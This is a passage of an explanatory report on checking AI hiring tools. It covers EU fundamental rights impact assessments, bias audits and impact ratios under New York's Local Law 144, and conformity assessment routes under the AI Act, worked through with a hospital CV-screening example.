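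HUDERIA, a non-binding method that the Council of Europe's committee on AI adopted in 2024, gives affected people a larger role. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states and is separate from the EU. Users of the method first analyse the context to decide whether a full assessment is worthwhile. They then identify the people whom the system could affect and plan how to involve them. Next, they assess the effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, considering how serious each effect is, how many people it reaches, how reversible it is and how likely it is. Finally, they draw up a plan to reduce the harm.

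Discussion is slow, and its quality depends on who attends. Rejected applicants are hard to involve because the hospital does not stay in contact with them, and those who hope to apply again may not want to criticise it. A nurses' association or an organisation of migrant workers could speak for some of them. Without such participants, the discussion is between colleagues who mostly want the project to go ahead.

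#### Reusing information by machine

The computer scientists Pandit and Rintamäki treat the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) as an information process. They list 18 kinds of information that a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) draws on, including purposes, categories of people, duration and profiling, and examine where an FRIA can reuse them. An organisation can do the DPIA first and use its material in the FRIA, or carry out both at once. An FRIA also needs information that a DPIA may lack, such as whether applicants know about the system and whether users can correct its output.

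In their second paper, Rintamäki and Pandit turn the six elements into an ontology, a formal vocabulary that lets different programs exchange information without confusing its meaning. The ontology distinguishes a system's intended purpose from its intended use. The CV tool's intended purpose is to rank applicants, but one hospital may use it to decide which CVs to read first and another to reject everyone who scores below 50. These two uses carry different risks.

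If a tool's vendor reports a fault, a program could search records in this format for every FRIA that mentions the tool. It could also warn the hospital that a software update has made part of its assessment out of date. But a person still has to judge how much it matters that eight nurses a year lose an interview, and what to enter in the ontology's fields for risks, consequences and safeguards.

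### A short assessment for the hospital

A first version of the hospital's FRIA could fit on a page:

| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Process | The tool ranks applications for nursing and administrative posts; a recruiter reads from the top and chooses whom to interview |
| Period and frequency | Two years; every vacancy; about 2,000 applications a year, half of them for nursing posts |
| People affected | All applicants, especially nurses who trained abroad, older applicants and people with career breaks or disabilities; staff who apply for internal posts |
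| Risks | Low scores for foreign training, for breaks due to illness or childcare, and for trade union work; applicants cannot find out why they failed |
| Oversight | For each vacancy the recruiter also reads ten CVs chosen at random from the bottom half, and may overrule the ranking |
| If harm occurs | A second person re-reads the CV on request; a named manager can suspend the tool |

The assessment involves more rights than data protection and non-discrimination. Low scores for trade union work would affect freedom of association, and low scores for career breaks could affect equality between women and men or the integration of people with disabilities. All applicants have an interest in the freedom to work. If they cannot find out why they failed, they can hardly use their right to an effective remedy.

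The risk to foreign-trained nurses starts with the old hiring decisions in the training data. Suppose the vendor's instructions give the error rates used earlier, with 21% of strong foreign-trained nurses and 12% of strong home-trained ones ranked in the bottom half of the list. If recruiters miss 90% of the strong applicants in that half, about 19 of the hospital's 100 strong foreign-trained applicants a year would lose an interview. At the home-trained rate, about 11 would, so the difference in error rates means about eight more foreign-trained nurses lose an interview each year.

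For most of the eight, the harm is a few weeks' delay before they find another job. It is much more serious for a nurse who will lose her residence permit if she has no job.

The hospital's main safeguard would not protect most of the people affected. If a vacancy attracts 100 applications, the bottom half contains 50 CVs, and a random check of ten has only a 20% chance of including any particular nurse in that half. The check would therefore protect about four of the 19, though it is useful for discovering that the tool has a problem.

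A more effective measure would be to read every low-ranked CV with a foreign nursing qualification. If there are about 100 of these a year and each takes four minutes, this would take the hospital less than seven hours a year. The hospital should include this measure in the FRIA, even though the only measures Article 27 requires it to describe are oversight and what happens after harm occurs.

The nurses whom the recruiter still misses need a remedy. The rejection letter could tell them that a program ranked their application and that a second person will re-read it on request. If the second reader finds a nurse suitable, the hospital interviews her for this post, or for the next one if this post is already filled. After several such cases, the manager suspends the tool for nursing vacancies and informs the vendor and the authority. Article 86 of the AI Act also gives people a right to an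 explanation of certain decisions that rely on a high-risk system. These measures depend on rejected applicants complaining, and many won't, so the hospital should not treat a low number of complaints as good news.

### Can anyone score a right?

Many lawyers object to treating rights like safety risks. An engineer can accept a risk because it is small, but a court reviewing an interference with a right applies tests that a rating of likelihood and severity does not settle. The court asks whether the interference serves a legitimate aim and helps to achieve it, whether a milder measure would do, and whether the burden is out of proportion to the benefit. Lewis and colleagues add that, under Article 52(1) of the Charter, any limitation must also respect the essence of the right.

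Suppose the hospital's committee rates the risk to foreign-trained nurses as "medium" and accepts it. The tool saves about 33 hours a year on nursing posts by letting recruiters skip the bottom half of the list (500 CVs at four minutes each). Reading the 100 or so low-ranked CVs with foreign qualifications would take seven of those hours and prevent most of the harm. Under EU equality law, an employer that puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage through an apparently neutral practice must show that the practice is appropriate and necessary. The hospital would struggle to show this if it refused to spend the seven hours, even though it had rated the risk as "medium".

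An intrusion that rates highly for severity may still be lawful. For example, a criminal record check on a nurse who will work with children intrudes seriously on her privacy, but it may be lawful because children's safety is important and no milder measure offers the same protection.

Combining the ratings for several rights can also hide a serious risk to one of them. If the hospital rates the risk to three rights at 1 and to a fourth at 4, the average is 1.75, which looks low although the fourth rating is at the top of the scale. Adding up effects across people causes a similar problem. Faster recruitment might benefit thousands of patients slightly, and enough small benefits would outweigh almost any harm to a few nurses, which is the kind of trade-off that rights exist partly to prevent.

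Ferrigno and colleagues propose assessing effects on rights without numbers. One of them, Claudio Novelli, had earlier helped develop a formula that gave rights numerical weights. In the newer approach, assessors describe concrete scenarios of how an organisation might use the system, then identify which legal duties each use could break and which rights it would promote or demote. They resolve conflicts by defeasible reasoning, in which a conclusion stands until somebody produces a stronger reason against it. For example, the conclusion that the hospital may rank applications to save time fails if the ranking disadvantages an ethnic group, but it may stand again if the hospital reads the low-ranked foreign CVs. The steps are easy to follow and to challenge. The approach is still only a conceptual framework, and Ferrigno and colleagues leave a formal model and working algorithms to future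 research.

Defenders of ratings can reply that a legal judgement needs some of the same information, because nobody can decide whether a burden is excessive without knowing how grave it is, how many people bear it and whether it can be undone. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which Mantelero treats as part of the background to the FRIA, use these three criteria to judge severity. A written rating commits the hospital to an answer that an authority can later question. It also helps a small team decide which of a dozen risks to examine first.

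This reply is convincing as long as the rating is one step in the argument. In the FRAIA it is, because the group grades the interference and then still has to justify it. Mantelero also avoids the worst arithmetic problem by refusing to average. The reply does not work for a method that produces a single total and treats a low total as permission to proceed. Even with a good method, a busy hospital director may look at the colour in the last column and skip the reasoning. The safest course for the hospital is to rate each right separately and then write a paragraph on necessity and proportionality for every risk above the lowest level. It can take much of this from its DPIA.

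### What organisations do now

This dispute does not yet affect most organisations. FRA's *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the main study of current practice, found that none of the providers or deployers interviewed assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way.

The agency published the study on 4 December 2025. According to Agence Europe's *European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights calls for better assessment of impact*, it draws on 38 interviews with providers, users and experts who worked in asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. The agency conducted the interviews between summer 2024 and early 2025. Van der Have (2025), in *Assessing high-risk artificial intelligence*, describes how it also did desk research and held a small number of focus groups and interviews with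 people whose rights high-risk AI systems could affect.

The providers and deployers mostly assessed risks related to data protection, technical performance, the law or their own business. Some also looked for bias, but they did little to assess effects on rights other than data protection and non-discrimination. Riehle (2025) summarises the study in *Assessing Fundamental Rights Risks in High-Risk AI Systems* and reports that organisations gave limited attention to the presumption of innocence, fair trials and access to remedies. In the hospital's case, this would mean doing a careful DPIA and perhaps testing for bias, but having no plan for the nurse who wants to challenge her rejection.

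Thirty-eight interviews, some of them with outside experts, are too few to show how common any practice is across the EU. The Act was also new at the time, its duties did not yet apply and many interviewees were waiting for guidance, so practice may have improved since. But organisations that agree to talk to a rights agency about their AI are probably more interested in the subject than most, so the absence of even one structured assessment is striking.

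Several interviewees told FRA that the Act would help providers build better systems and compete on equal terms. But some were unsure whether their system was high-risk, and in some cases people who discussed the same system disagreed about this. A deployer that wrongly decides its system is not high-risk may never start an FRIA.

Organisations often relied heavily on human oversight to reduce the risks they did identify. Riehle notes that automation bias or unnoticed errors can make this oversight ineffective. FRA also found that self-assessment is often insufficient, partly because organisations lack the knowledge and may do only the minimum. The hospital could complete all six elements of Article 27 and still rely for oversight on a recruiter who has an hour per vacancy and cannot tell which candidates she has missed.

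## What does an algorithm audit measure, and what does it miss?

An algorithm audit can make up for some weaknesses of self-assessment, because the auditor has to compare the system with stated criteria. How much it helps depends on what the auditor examines, who pays for the audit and how much of the system the auditor may see. In hiring, the usual measure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. New York City has required employers to publish these ratios since July 2023, so most of the evidence on mandatory audits of hiring tools comes from there.

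### What auditors examine and what they can see

An auditor can examine an organisation, a model or an application. Suppose a hospital uses a vendor's tool to screen CVs. The auditor would examine the vendor by checking whether someone is responsible for bias tests and whether staff follow the written procedures. She would examine the model by running it on test CVs, and the application by studying recruitment at the hospital, including how far down the tool's list the recruiters read. A good result in one audit does not imply a good result in the others.

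Auditors also differ in their ties to the organisation. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) distinguishes internal auditors, who work there; external auditors, whom the organisation hires; and third-party auditors, such as regulators, journalists and researchers, who have no contract with it. Internal auditors know the system best but report to the people who built or bought it. External auditors can obtain data through their contract but want to be hired again. Third-party researchers have no such interest, but they often see no more of the system than an applicant does.

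The table shows what an auditor could learn about the CV tool at three levels of access.

| Access | What the auditor can establish | What she cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | How often the tool selects each group; if she may submit test CVs, whether changing one detail changes the score | Why the score changes; what recruiters do with it |
| Data and logs | Which real applicants the tool ranked low and whom recruiters interviewed; gaps in the training data | How well rejected applicants would have done; whether the records are complete |
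| Model internals | Which features the model relies on, at least for simple models; whether some of them stand in for sex or origin | Whether anyone suffers harm at a particular hospital |

Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access, which lets her submit inputs she chooses and observe the outputs. She can then attribute any difference in the outputs to the system. The vendor does not have to reveal its code, and the auditor can repeat the test after each update or try cases that have not yet arisen. But black-box tests cannot establish what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice, so Cen and Alur would give auditors more access where a case requires it.

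In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) tested eight language models on 801 real applications for teaching posts in a Texas school district. They made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of two sexes and four racial or ethnic groups, by changing names, pronouns and similar details. The models then rated the applicants from 1 to 5. They rated women moderately higher than men on average, and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than white ones. Differences in qualifications cannot explain these gaps, because all versions of an application had the same qualifications.

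The result may not hold for other models or jobs, and some researchers have found gaps in the opposite direction. Another limitation is that a tool that deletes names before scoring would pass the test, even if it marked people down for something often associated with ethnic origin. At the hospital, the foreign-trained nurses' problem is their degree, so an auditor who only swapped names could easily find nothing wrong.

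### The impact ratio, worked through

Suppose 1,000 people apply for the hospital's administrative posts in a year, and the hospital shortlists everyone who scores at least 70. The tool puts 180 of the 600 men and 88 of the 400 women on the shortlist:

Impact ratio = (88 / 400) / (180 / 600) = 22% / 30% = 0.73

Under the "four-fifths rule", US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The rule has no force in the EU, and even in the US it isn't the legal test for discrimination. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) quotes the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) as calling the rule "merely a rule of thumb". An employer with a ratio of 0.73 can expect questions but may have a good answer, while an employer with a ratio of 0.85 may still be discriminating.

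#### Sampling error

The ratio comes from one year's applicants, and another year's applicants would give a somewhat different figure. The next table shows the same calculation for an employer with a tenth as many applicants.

| | 1,000 applicants | 100 applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Men selected | 180 of 600 (30%) | 18 of 60 (30%) |
| Women selected | 88 of 400 (22%) | 9 of 40 (22.5%) |
| Impact ratio | 0.73 | 0.75 |
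| 95% confidence interval | 0.59 to 0.92 | 0.38 to 1.50 |
| Probability of a gap at least this large if both sexes had the same chance | 0.5% | 41% |

Chance could easily explain the gap with 100 applicants, but it is a poor explanation with 1,000. The interval for the 100 applicants includes values at which the tool would favour women. If the small employer had shortlisted one more woman, its ratio would have been 0.83, above the four-fifths threshold.

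Even the larger sample cannot establish that the tool's underlying ratio is below 0.8, because the interval extends to 0.92. The auditor's conclusion therefore depends on who has to prove what. Cen and Alur suggest treating an audit as a statistical hypothesis test, in which the starting assumption works like a legal presumption. If the auditor presumes that the tool is fair until the data show a difference between the sexes, the large employer fails and the small one passes. If the employer has to show that the ratio is at least 0.8, both fail. The first rule would let almost all small employers pass, while under the second they could hardly ever collect enough data to do so.

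#### What the ratio leaves out

An impact ratio does not measure accuracy. Suppose the vendor adjusts the tool until it shortlists 120 women, or 30%, which raises the ratio to 1. Suppose also that 150 of the men and 100 of the women are strong candidates, and that the tool shortlists 120 of the strong men but only 50 of the strong women. The other 70 women it shortlists are weaker candidates. The tool leaves out half of the strong women and a fifth of the strong men, even though the ratio is 1.

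A low ratio can suggest bias where there is none. Gaebler and colleagues point out that a gap in selection rates may come from a biased model or from real differences between the groups who applied, and the ratio alone cannot show which. The ratio's great advantage is that nobody has to judge who the strong candidates are. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) accept this as a reason to use the ratio on systems in operation, but consider it too limited to show whether a system is fair.

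Missing data can also change the result. Suppose another 100 applicants did not state their sex. Gerchick and colleagues calculate bounds by assuming that everyone with missing data belongs to one group. If all 100 were women and the tool shortlisted none of them, the women's rate would be 88 of 500 and the ratio 0.59. If it shortlisted all of them, the ratio would be 1.25. Neither extreme is likely, but an auditor who reports 0.73 without mentioning the 100 people makes the figure look much more certain than it is.

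An audit of the tool also misses what recruiters do with the shortlist. If they interview half of the 180 shortlisted men but only a quarter of the 88 women, 15% of all male applicants and 5.5% of all female applicants get an interview. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is then 0.37 for the whole process, but an audit of the tool would still give 0.73. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino compare this to judging a finished dish by testing one ingredient. More careful recruiters could also narrow the gap, which the audit would miss too.

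### What New York's Local Law 144 requires

The New York City Council passed Local Law 144 in late 2021, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began to enforce it on 5 July 2023, after two delays. An employer may use an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, but not by age or disability. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

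The law requires employers to publish their ratios, whether high or low, but sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.4 has complied. According to JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, DCWP's guidance confirms that employers need not act on the results, although other discrimination law still applies. By contrast, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) reports that since 1 January 2026 Illinois's human rights law has expressly prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice when they use AI in those decisions.

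New York's lawmakers set no pass mark and relied on publicity instead. They expected job seekers to avoid employers with poor ratios, and employers to press vendors for fairer tools. This can work only if employers publish the audits, applicants find and understand them, and people who need a job are able to turn one down.

#### Which tools count

The law covers a tool only if it replaces human discretion or "substantially assists" it. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines this narrowly. A tool qualifies only if the employer relies solely on its output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other factors, including human decisions.

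Two New York employers could use the same CV tool and have different duties because they describe their procedures differently. A hospital's lawyers, for example, could argue that it needs no audit because the score only determines the order in which a recruiter reads the CVs, and she gives more weight to what she reads than to the score. They could argue this even though nobody reads the CVs at the bottom. The argument would fail under the EU's AI Act, because the tool profiles applicants.

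The narrow definition was deliberate. *Auditing Work* (Groves et al., 2024) analysed the 46 comments in the last public consultation and found that vendors had pressed for narrower definitions and more exceptions. Civil society groups often asked DCWP to drop the "substantially assist" test because employers could use it to exempt themselves, but DCWP kept it.

#### The problem with the median

For tools that give scores, such as the CV tool, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants, then divides one group's share by another's to get the ratio. DCWP's first draft compared average scores instead. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues argue in *Local Law 144* (2023) that neither method reliably detects bias. They worked at Holistic AI, a company that carries out such audits.

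In one of their theoretical cases, two groups' scores both centre on 50 but differ in spread, with standard deviations of 8 and 12. Half of each group scores above the median, so the ratio of their success rates is 1. But if the employer interviews only people who score at least 62, 16% of the more spread-out group succeed and only 7% of the other, which gives a ratio of 0.42. The hospital therefore learns little from a test at the median if its recruiters read only the top of the list.

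Filippi and colleagues then examined scores for 77,460 real candidates. A recruitment company had trained ten models and selected candidates who scored at least 50 out of 100. For each model, the researchers compared the ratios at the median score with those at the company's real cut-off, once for sex and once for ethnicity. In 16 of the 20 comparisons, both methods led to the same conclusion under the four-fifths rule. In three, the median method missed a ratio below 0.8, and in one it found a ratio below 0.8 when the real cut-off did not. One of the three misses was trivial (0.800 at the median against 0.786 at the cut-off). The other two were larger, and both affected people of more than one ethnicity. In one model, the ratio for this group was 0.85 at the median and 0.75 at the cut-off.

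The median was usually adequate in this company's data, where the cut-off was in the middle of the scale. It is likely to do worse for employers that interview only a small fraction of applicants. When the cut-off is unknown, Filippi and colleagues propose using either the average ratio over all possible cut-offs or the share of cut-offs at which the ratio is at least 0.8, instead of the median. When an employer knows its cut-off, they recommend testing there, which the hospital could do in an afternoon.

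### What employers published

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) tested whether a job seeker could find the audits. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers, and found two more audits this way.

The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had published an audit and 12 a notice. The students often gave up after clicking through well over a dozen pages. None of the reports explained the figures well enough to help an applicant decide anything.

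These numbers do not show that 95% of employers broke the law. Some may not use such tools, some may have decided theirs falls outside the definition, and some may send the notice only after a person applies, and the students did not apply. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but cannot tell whether the others are violating the law. The sample also consisted largely of companies that recruit Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants.

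#### Why the published ratios look good

Of the 386 impact ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine, or about 2%, were below 0.8. Yet auditors told Groves and colleagues that many, if not most, of the tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule, and several said that clients had paid for an audit and then not published it. Employers have a financial reason to do this. The fine for one continuing violation is at most $547,500 a year, whereas a published ratio of 0.6 could help rejected applicants or the EEOC bring a much more expensive case. Unpublished audits could explain why so few of the published ratios are below 0.8, but the tools may really be that fair, and a few auditors' recollections can't establish how common the practice is.

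Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer, and by early November 2024 they had collected 44 reports containing 116 audits. At least one ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of these audits. The earlier study counted individual ratios rather than audits, and low ratios can be rare overall yet appear in many audits because each audit contains several ratios. An audit that covers two sexes, seven racial or ethnic groups and all fourteen combinations contains 23. If each ratio had an independent 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, about 41% of such audits (1 − 0.977²³) would contain at least one. Some low ratios will be due to chance, since many of the combined groups are small.

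#### The data behind the ratios

Gerchick and colleagues found more serious problems in how employers and auditors had produced the figures. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' sex or race was unknown, and in several audits these applicants far outnumbered the rest. Under the worst-case assumption described above, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. If the applicants with missing data resembled the others in sex and race, which nobody can check, the share would be 28%.

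The law lets an auditor use "test data" if an employer has too few real records, and 16% of the reports did so. One auditor created applicants' scores with a random number generator. Such data can show that the auditor's software runs, but not how the tool treats applicants.

Employers may also pool their records with those of others that use the same tool. This helps with small samples like the 100 applicants above, but readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. Several companies that used the vendor HireVue appeared to have published partly identical results. Foreign-trained applicants make up 18% of the hospital's nursing applicants, but they could be a much smaller share of a pooled audit if the other employers attract hardly any.

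Auditors also calculated the ratios differently, because they disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. The law requires dividing each group's rate by the highest rate, so no ratio should exceed 1, but 54% of the audits contained at least one that did.

Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino object that this removes some of the people most exposed to bias. In New York City's census figures, Native Americans, Pacific Islanders, and men and women of two or more races would all fall below 2% if an auditor looked at each sex separately. Groups are excluded because small samples are unreliable, but a percentage is a poor way to identify small samples. In Filippi and colleagues' data set, an auditor could have left out a group of 1,500 people, which is large enough for a useful estimate, yet an auditor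 with data on only 100 applicants would have to report on a group of two.

### How the city enforced the law

DCWP relied on complaints, although few rejected applicants could know that a tool had scored them or that the law covered it. On 2 December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The department received two complaints about such tools in that period, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026).

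The Comptroller's staff also reviewed 32 companies themselves and found 17 possible violations where DCWP had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The 17 instances may involve fewer than 17 companies, and nobody has established that each was a violation. Still, a gap this large probably means that the law's scope is unclear or that at least one of the two bodies did not check carefully. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised both the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

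The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, including getting technical help from the city's Office of Technology and Innovation and investigating without waiting for a complaint. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that DCWP has committed to adopting most of them. DCI carries out bias audits, so it would benefit from stricter enforcement.

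The audit requirement appears to have stayed the same in 2026. DCWP's page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* still listed the 2023 rule in July. New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026), which became Local Law 25, orders research into how algorithmic tools affect employees but does not set a pass mark. In May, Council Member Julie Won introduced a bill to create an AI oversight office within DCWP that would receive complaints and recommend enforcement but could not impose fines itself. In October, shortly before a Council hearing on AI, DCWP's commissioner, Samuel Levine, outlined a strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. Better enforcement would produce more audits, but a compliant employer could still publish a poor ratio and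 keep using the tool.

### Who audits, and who pays?

Local Law 144 requires that the auditor have no financial stake in the employer or the tool, but the employer chooses and pays the auditor. To study how this works in practice, Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts between July and December 2023. They sent 42 invitations, and not every firm with a published audit took part.

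The interviewees disagreed on what an auditor is. Some prepared companies for an audit, some calculated the ratios, some advised on reducing bias, and some certified that another firm had done the audit properly. Several offered more than one of these services, and two said that consulting on responsible AI earned them more than helping with audits. A firm that hopes to sell advice afterwards has a reason not to upset the client. US law prohibits financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit, but Local Law 144 has no comparably detailed rule. Groves and colleagues also heard of early audits done by another department of the audited employer, on the theory that the department counted as independent.

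A closer relationship between auditor and client has some merit. One auditor said he could do a better audit after helping the client put its data in order. Others thought an auditor should give no advice at all, and so declined to call themselves auditors. The argument for helping is reasonable for a first audit, when the client may not know what records it holds. It becomes weaker each year, because the auditor is then checking arrangements he helped design.

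Even an auditor with no conflict of interest depends on other people's data. The employer has the legal duty, but the vendor usually holds the records, and some vendors refused to share them or cited confidentiality agreements. One interviewee said an auditor acting in bad faith could easily pick rows that gave "stellar results". Another described a client that had no records of applicants' sex and assumed that half were women. Wright and colleagues note that in air pollution monitoring, researchers have caught both firms and their outside auditors reporting false data.

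#### Assurance audits and accreditation

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) proposes borrowing more from financial auditing. In its "criterion audit", an independent auditor derives criteria from a law or standard, publishes them, and decides whether a system meets each one. The criteria must be precise enough for the evidence to support a clear yes or no. The auditor would need standardised training and accreditation, and would have to publish at least part of the result. The client could still pay the auditor, provided there were strict safeguards against conflicts of interest.

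The auditor can test the system herself or check the client's tests. Lam and colleagues base their procedure on the second method. The auditor first establishes what the system does, then checks the client's documents against the criteria. This is more efficient for companies with their own test teams, and the auditor doesn't have to judge her own tests. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that it also makes rubber-stamping easier. An auditor who reads the CV vendor's bias report can notice that it has no section on foreign-trained nurses, but she may not notice that someone has removed 300 of them from the data.

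A clear yes or no would help the hospital, which cannot interpret a table of 23 ratios. But the answer can only be as useful as the criteria. If an auditor applied this method to Local Law 144, a "pass" could mean that somebody had calculated the ratios correctly, not that they were acceptable. Most of the researchers have ties to BABL AI, a company that produced 16% of the audit reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection, so they know the practical problems well but would benefit from a larger market for such audits.

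Accreditation would mainly address auditors' competence. An accrediting body could require auditors to know that test data from a random number generator are worthless, and could exclude those who use them. In 2024 the field had training courses but no agreed standards or official certification bodies. However, accreditation would not stop auditors from being paid by the firms they audit. Notified bodies under the AI Act have the same problem, since they charge the providers they assess. The most direct of the other safeguards that Lam and colleagues mention is to have a public authority select the auditor, so that audit firms could no longer win business by being lenient. Making auditors liable for false assurances would also give them a reason to ask harder questions.

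Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who sell audit software, propose that regulators thoroughly re-examine a small random sample of audited systems. Officials would run each system with its developers and auditor, then compare the results with the data submitted. They also want the law to require recent, local data, because it currently allows records from any place and period. Random re-examination is probably the best safeguard against selective data, because neither the client nor the auditor could know in advance which audits would be checked. It would also be inexpensive, since Gerchick and colleagues found only 44 reports from the law's first sixteen months, and New York could re-examine a quarter of them by checking eleven.

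## How does a conformity assessment work, and who checks it?

Under the EU's AI Act, the main check on a hiring tool is the conformity assessment, which the vendor carries out itself before the first sale. New York instead requires employers to have an outside auditor examine their hiring tools every year. Conformity assessments have been used for decades for toys, lifts and medical devices. For some products, a notified body, which is an independent organisation designated by a state for this purpose, has to take part. The AI Act builds on this system, so who checks an AI system depends mostly on the product it belongs to or what it is used for.

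### The routes through Article 43

A provider can find its route by answering four questions in order:

1. Is the system high-risk because it belongs to a product in Section A of Annex I, such as a medical device or a lift? Then the provider follows the procedure in that product's own law and adds the AI Act's requirements to it. Since the Digital Omnibus, this clearly applies even if the system's use is also on the Annex III list.
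2. Does it belong to a product in Section B, such as a car or, since the Omnibus, a machine? Then Article 43 does not apply, and the sector's law has to supply the procedure.
3. Is it a biometric system on the Annex III list, for example one that recognises emotions? If the provider has fully applied harmonised standards, or common specifications from the Commission, it may choose between its own internal control (Annex VI) and a notified body (Annex VII). Otherwise it must use a notified body. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a market surveillance authority does the notified body's job.
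4. Does it serve any other use on the Annex III list? Then the provider uses internal control and has no other option.

The CV-screening tool reaches the fourth question. Its vendor could pay a private company for a certificate, but that certificate would have no legal effect under Article 43. The European Union's Omnibus added an annex listing the types of AI for which a state can designate a notified body. The annex has codes for products and biometric systems, but none for recruitment.

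Providers of high-risk biometric systems can't yet choose between the assessment routes. The Commission has cited only the standard on quality management, so no provider can have followed harmonised standards for all the requirements. If this is still the case on 2 December 2027, every provider of a high-risk biometric system will need a notified body.

### Internal control: the vendor's file

Under Annex VI, the provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17. It examines its own technical documentation to decide whether the AI system meets the requirements. It also verifies that the way it developed the system, and the way it will monitor it after the sale, match the documentation.

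Most of the work is in the documentation. For the CV tool, the process would look roughly like this:

1. The vendor compiles the technical documentation that Annex IV prescribes. It describes the tool's purpose, version and main design choices, and where the 100,000 past applications came from and how staff cleaned and labelled them. It includes signed and dated test reports, the tool's accuracy for the groups it will be used on, the risk management records, a list of the standards applied and a plan for monitoring.
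2. It checks its quality management system. If it has followed EN 18286, the one finished standard, it can rely on a presumption that this part is in order.
3. It goes through Articles 8 to 15 and compares each requirement with the evidence in the file.
4. It checks that the file is true, for instance that the developers ran the tests in the version they are about to sell.
5. It signs the EU declaration of conformity, which states that the vendor alone is responsible for it, and keeps the declaration and the documentation for ten years.
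6. It adds the CE marking, in digital form if the tool is only available online, and registers itself and the tool in the EU database.

A conscientious vendor and a careless one would differ most in the third step. In the earlier example, the test could not show whether the gap between foreign-trained and home-trained nurses exceeded the 5 percentage points the vendor had decided to tolerate. Under Annex VI, the vendor, which wants to sell the tool, also decides whether to collect more data or treat the result as good enough.

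Outsiders see little of the assessment. The public database entry contains the tool's purpose, a short description of its data and logic, the declaration and the instructions for use. The test reports stay with the vendor unless an authority requests them. The hospital could make access to them a condition of purchase, and a large public buyer probably has enough bargaining power to get it.

### What a notified body would do differently

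Under Annex VII, the provider applies to a notified body of its choice, pays it, and declares that it has not made the same application to any other. The notified body first examines the quality management system, then the technical documentation of each AI system.

Where relevant and necessary, the notified body gets full access to the training, validation and test data. It can demand more evidence or further tests, and must run its own if the provider's tests do not satisfy it. As a last resort, it can ask for access to the trained model, including its parameters. If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate, which for Annex III systems lasts up to four years and can be renewed after a reassessment. If the system fails because of its training data, the provider must retrain it before applying again.

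The notified body then returns for periodic audits, in which it may test the system again, and the provider must tell the notified body about planned changes. Annex VI, which covers internal control, has no equivalent requirements. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that internal control requires only a one-time assessment of the quality management system and the monitoring arrangements.

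A notified body that examined the CV tool could have required more foreign-trained nurses in the test set before any hospital bought the tool. It might not have done so, because no standard yet specifies what gap is tolerable.

### AI inside regulated products

The route for regulated products is the hardest to follow because it involves a dozen other laws. Jacobs, Kuch and two co-authors work at the German Accreditation Body, DAkkS, which checks the competence of organisations that test and certify. Their article expresses their own views, though DAkkS would have more work if the law required more outside assessment.

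#### The cross table

Jacobs and colleagues listed 31 assessment procedures from the AI Act, the product laws in Section A and the EU's general framework for such laws. Their table has a row for each procedure and a column for each product category. A cross marks each procedure that a manufacturer may use for a product, and procedures with the same small number next to their crosses are used together. If Modules B and C2 carry the number 1, Module G the number 2 and Module H1 the number 3, the manufacturer can combine B with C2, or use G or H1 alone.

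The modules are standard building blocks from a 2008 EU decision. There are eight, A to H, some with variants. These matter most here:

| Module | Outside body's task | Audit of the quality management system |
|---|---|---|
| A | None | No |
| B | Examines the design or a specimen of the product | No |
| C (after B) | None; the manufacturer ensures that production matches the approved type | No |
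| F (after B) | Checks every item or a sample against the approved type | No |
| G | Checks a single item | No |
| H | Audits the manufacturer's system for design, production and testing | Yes |
| H1 | As H, and also examines the design | Yes |

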